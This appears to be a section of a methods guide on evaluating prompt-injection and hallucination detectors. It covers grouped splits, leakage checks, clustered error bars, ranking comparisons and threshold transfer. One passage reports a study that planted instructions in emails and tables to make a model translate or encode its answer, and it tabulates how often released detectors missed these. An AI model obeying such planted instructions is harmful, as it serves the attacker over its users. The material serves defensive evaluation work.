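Grouped splits easily end up with different shares of positive examples because groups differ in size and labels. Goehausen and Sousa compared F1 on a random split and a grouped one. In an earlier version of their work, the grouped test sets varied in their share of attacks, so the difference in F1 reflected both leakage and label balance. They now choose groups so that each test set has about the same share of attacks.

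Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 30% of harmless prompts, whichever split it faces:

| Share of attacks in the test set | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.82 |
| 80% | 86% | 0.91 |

Comparing the first and last rows would show a large split gap even though the detector behaves identically in both. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of attacks. If a few large groups make it impossible to match that share across splits, evaluators can weight the test examples or compare detection and false positive rates instead of accuracy.

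### A leak that nobody read

The first version of KinyaMed, the triage dataset built by expanding short phrases into many rows, had a split that held out whole families of phrases. The overlap counts saved with the split correctly showed that no family was on both sides and that no test row had the same text as a training row.

The same file recorded that all 114,321 test rows reused a phrase from the training data. One phrase could occur in several families, so phrases from a held-out family could still appear in the training data. Because the phrase determined the label, a classifier could pass the test by memorizing phrases. Bayizere reports that this figure was in the file from the start, but people looked only at the two zeros.

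A stricter similarity check would not catch every such overlap. In KinyaMed, a patient may describe a fever and rash in the first person, and a relative may describe the same condition in the third. Those two phrasings have a word overlap of 0.40, far below the 0.85 at which the project's check counts phrases as duplicates. By an early count that Bayizere can no longer reproduce, 60 of 61 such conditions had their two phrasings in separate groups. The program that splits the data now uses the authors' records of which phrases describe the same condition. People who create a dataset should therefore record its groups as they write it, because others may be unable to reconstruct them from the text.

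The overlap count should use the unit named in the claim. An evaluation script can stop when that count isn't zero, so nobody has to remember to check it.

### Five cheap checks

| Check | Reassuring result | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to guess each example's source dataset | Accuracy close to guessing | A detector could use the source to predict the label if sources differ in their share of positives |
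| Score a baseline that uses only the wording | Well below the detector | Wording alone could explain the detector's score |
| Score a rule that knows only the domain | Well below the detector's pooled score | Different error rates across domains could explain the pooled score |
| Shuffle the labels, retrain and test | AUROC near 0.5 | Information about the test labels is reaching training |
| Count what training and test share | Zero for the held-out unit | The test does not hold out that unit |

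The first three checks can show that a shortcut is available, but not that the detector uses it. For example, ReDeEP's scores on individual RAGTruth tasks were better evidence of whether it used the shortcut than the domain-only rule was.

The shuffled-label check works only if the detector is retrained on the shuffled labels. Goehausen and Sousa instead compared their detector's existing predictions with shuffled labels, got an AUROC of 0.51, and concluded that there was no leakage. But a detector that had memorized the entire test set would also score about 0.5, because its predictions would have no relation to the shuffled labels. The F1 in the same check was 84%, which is what a rule that flags everything would score on data with 73% attacks.

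Even with retraining, shuffling individual labels doesn't detect leakage through groups, because it breaks the link between answers to the same question. Evaluators can test for this leakage by giving the ten answers to one question the ten labels from another. After this swap, a detector that recognizes questions can still score above 0.5 on a random split, but it should fall to about 0.5 when whole questions are held out.

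AUROC scores produced by chance vary around 0.5, by an amount that depends on the number of examples. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth answers, 153 of them hallucinated. If the answers are independent, shuffled labels would give an AUROC between about 0.445 and 0.555 in 95% of cases. One of their methods scored 0.57, just outside that range, but they tested 22 methods, and about one would be expected to fall outside it by luck even if none could detect hallucinations.

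Evaluators can run two more checks with little effort. The first is to train a classifier to tell training examples from test examples. Its AUROC should be near 0.5 on a random split and higher on a topic split. The second is to correlate the detector's scores with text length. Goehausen and Sousa treat a correlation stronger than 0.3 in either direction as a warning, and they calculate it within each source because opposite correlations can cancel out in the pooled data.

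### Counting related answers

Ten answers to one question provide less information than one answer to each of ten questions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, known as the design effect. For groups of *m* answers in which any two have correlation *r*, it is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

The formula follows from the variance of a sum. If each answer's score has variance *v*, the sum of *m* independent scores has variance *mv*. Correlation adds *rv* for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, which gives a total of *mv*[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]. The design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, is the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance.

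Suppose a test has 817 questions, as TruthfulQA does, with ten answers to each, and *r* is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 8,170 answers count as 8,170 / 5.5, or about 1,485 independent ones. The error bars should be √5.5, or about 2.3, times as wide as those from a calculation that ignores the groups. Sampling more answers per question helps little, because with this correlation the effective number can never exceed 817 / 0.5 = 1,634.

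The correlation *r* varies considerably between tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports error bars for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, calculated with and without accounting for groups. The last column of the table gives the value of *r* that the design effect implies if all groups are the same size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Increase in error bars | Implied *r* |
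|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 times | 0.54 |
| MGSM (math in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 times | 0.28 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 times | 0.09 |

Evaluators don't have to estimate *r*. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which also work when groups differ in size. For each group *g*, add up the differences between its scores and the overall average, and call the sum *S₉*. With *n* scores in total,

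standard error = √(sum of *S₉*² over all groups) / *n*

The standard error grows when errors within a group tend to go in the same direction, because the differences add up, whereas unrelated errors mostly cancel out.

According to *GYROval*, clustered standard errors are too small when there are fewer than about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. *Position* (2025) argues against the usual normal approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred examples, and proposes a Bayesian model of the groups for small tests.

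The number of groups needed also depends on how close the result is to the required standard. Bayizere calculated that an 80% chance of confirming that a detection rate exceeds 91% requires 365 independent sentences if the true rate is 95%, but 1,535 if it is 93%.

### An interval from six datasets

When the claim is about new datasets, each dataset counts as one observation. Fomin's six gaps between accuracy on familiar and held-out datasets were 20.1, 25.4, 18.0, 16.6, 1.2 and 2.5 points. Their mean is 14.0 and their standard deviation is 9.9. With six observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval is

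14.0 ± 2.57 × 9.9 / √6

or roughly 3.6 to 24.3 points. The average gap is probably above zero, but it could be small or very large.

Treating each prompt as an observation would give a very different impression. Weighted by the number of prompts in the official test sets, the six gaps average 19.8 points, with a margin of only about half a point. Mosscap alone supplies 57% of those prompts. The margin reflects how much the average might change with new prompts from the same six datasets, not how much the gap might differ on a seventh dataset.

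The wider interval is also only approximate. The six datasets are the ones that came with an official test set, so they aren't a random sample of the datasets a detector might be used on. Four of the gaps are above 16 points and two are below 3, so they don't follow the bell curve that the calculation assumes.

The two accuracies behind each gap also come from different pools of prompts. Fomin measured accuracy on familiar datasets with the official test sets, and on held-out datasets with the benchmark's own samples. For the deepset dataset, the pools had 116 and 546 prompts, so sampling error alone is about eight points either way, and the gap of 2.5 points could easily be zero. Evaluators should measure both accuracies on the same test prompts.

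### Testing a reversal in ranking

Suppose detector A beats detector B on a random split but loses when questions are held out. Evaluators can resample whole questions to check whether this reversal is more than chance. They need scores from both detectors for every question under both splits, which cross-validation can provide.

1. Draw questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test. Each question comes with all its answers, and some questions will appear more than once.
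2. On these questions, calculate A's AUROC minus B's under each split, and the change in that lead between the splits.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the values for each lead and for the change.

Suppose the interval for A's lead over B is 2 to 8 points on the random split and −7 to 1 with questions held out, and the interval for the fall in the lead is 4 to 12. The split then clearly affected the comparison, and A's lead is no longer established. But B might not be better either, because the interval with questions held out includes zero. It would have to lie entirely below zero to show a full reversal.

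Both detectors must face the same resampled questions. They tend to find the same ones difficult, and comparing them question by question removes that shared variation. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

√(*a*² + *b*² − 2*cab*)

where *a* and *b* are the two detectors' standard errors and *c* is the correlation between their scores. If both standard errors are 2 points and the correlation is 0.5, the result is 2.0 points. Ignoring the correlation would give 2.8. A lead of 5 points is statistically significant in the first case but not in the second.

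When the test holds out people, templates or datasets, evaluators should resample those units. Resampling can't produce a trustworthy confidence interval from only a handful of datasets. It also keeps the trained detectors fixed, so it ignores the variation from retraining them. Evaluators should repeat the comparison with several random seeds and several assignments of groups to the training and test sets, and report how often the ranking of the detectors changes.

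Comparing many detectors produces some false reversals. Ten detectors form 45 pairs, and even if none truly differed, about two pairs would show a significant difference at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, corrects for this across all the pairs, including those a researcher might leave out of a report.

### Thresholds and confidence on new data

A detector's threshold stays the same when the data change, so it should also stay the same in a stricter test. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) sets the threshold for each of its own detectors on validation data and keeps it for the ordinary test and all the harder ones. Released detectors from other developers keep their default threshold of 0.5. The study doesn't compare detection rates between the two groups because a difference could come from where the thresholds were set.

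On familiar data, the exact threshold may hardly matter. In Goehausen and Sousa's cross-validation, the chosen thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, yet F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. They read this as a sign of stability, but it could also mean that few familiar prompts score between 0.20 and 0.65, in which case the choice could matter much more on a new source. In another check, they test this directly by finding the threshold that would give each source the same false positive rate and measuring how much these thresholds vary.

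In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) shows that a detector's threshold can transfer poorly to new data. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in one dataset of direct prompts, then left it unchanged on other data. In one test, Biswas planted instructions in emails and tables that changed the model's output, for example by making it translate or encode its answer, but contained nothing harmful.

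| Detector | AUROC | Attacks missed | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.424 | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M parameters | 0.625 | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M parameters | 0.585 | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, asked to judge | 0.909 | 80.5% | 0.1% |

ProtectAI's classifier and Qwen need different remedies. ProtectAI's classifier ranked attacks below harmless documents more often than not, so moving its threshold would not make it useful. Qwen usually ranked attacks above harmless documents, but it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents instead of the intended 1%. An operator could lower its threshold using only harmless documents from the new source. The original thresholds were also imprecise, because the dataset had only 399 harmless prompts, and 1% of those is about four.

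*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that the detectors with the best rankings did not always perform best at strict false positive rates.

Biswas also argues that these detectors are extremely confident when they miss an attack. Across the tests, the three released detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, but their average confidence that a missed attack was harmless was always at least 0.99. Much of this confidence follows from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack has to score below the threshold, so the detector's confidence that it was harmless could not have been lower than 0.97.

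The study's calibration results are more useful. A detector is calibrated if about 20% of the prompts it scores at 0.2 are attacks, and likewise for other scores. Calibration error is the average difference between the scores and the actual share of attacks. On a set of injected scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard had a calibration error of 0.062. But the set had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so a detector that scored everything zero would have an error of 60/838, or 0.072. When attacks are rare, a low calibration error doesn't show that a detector recognizes them.

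Biswas therefore measures the error on attacks alone, which was 0.907 for the same detector. The average attack scored only about 0.09, so an operator should not treat a low score as evidence of safety. But a high error on attacks alone doesn't prove poor calibration, because a detector that gave every document a score of 0.072, the true share of attacks, would be perfectly calibrated and still have an error of 0.928. Although Prompt Guard's scores were poor as probabilities, they were still useful for ranking, and it caught 78% of these attacks because its threshold was only 0.004.

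### Checklist for someone else's result

- Which claim does the score support, and does the split hold out the unit named in that claim?
- How many distinct questions, people, templates or datasets are in the test?
- Which data did the researchers use to choose the threshold, layer and settings?
- Do the two splits have the same label balance and amount of training data, and ideally the same test examples?
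- How well do a wording baseline and a domain-only rule score?
- Are there separate results for each domain or dataset?
- Do the error bars treat whole groups as the unit?
- If a ranking reversed, does the interval under the stricter split exclude zero?
- At the unchanged threshold, how many harmless examples from the new source does the detector flag?
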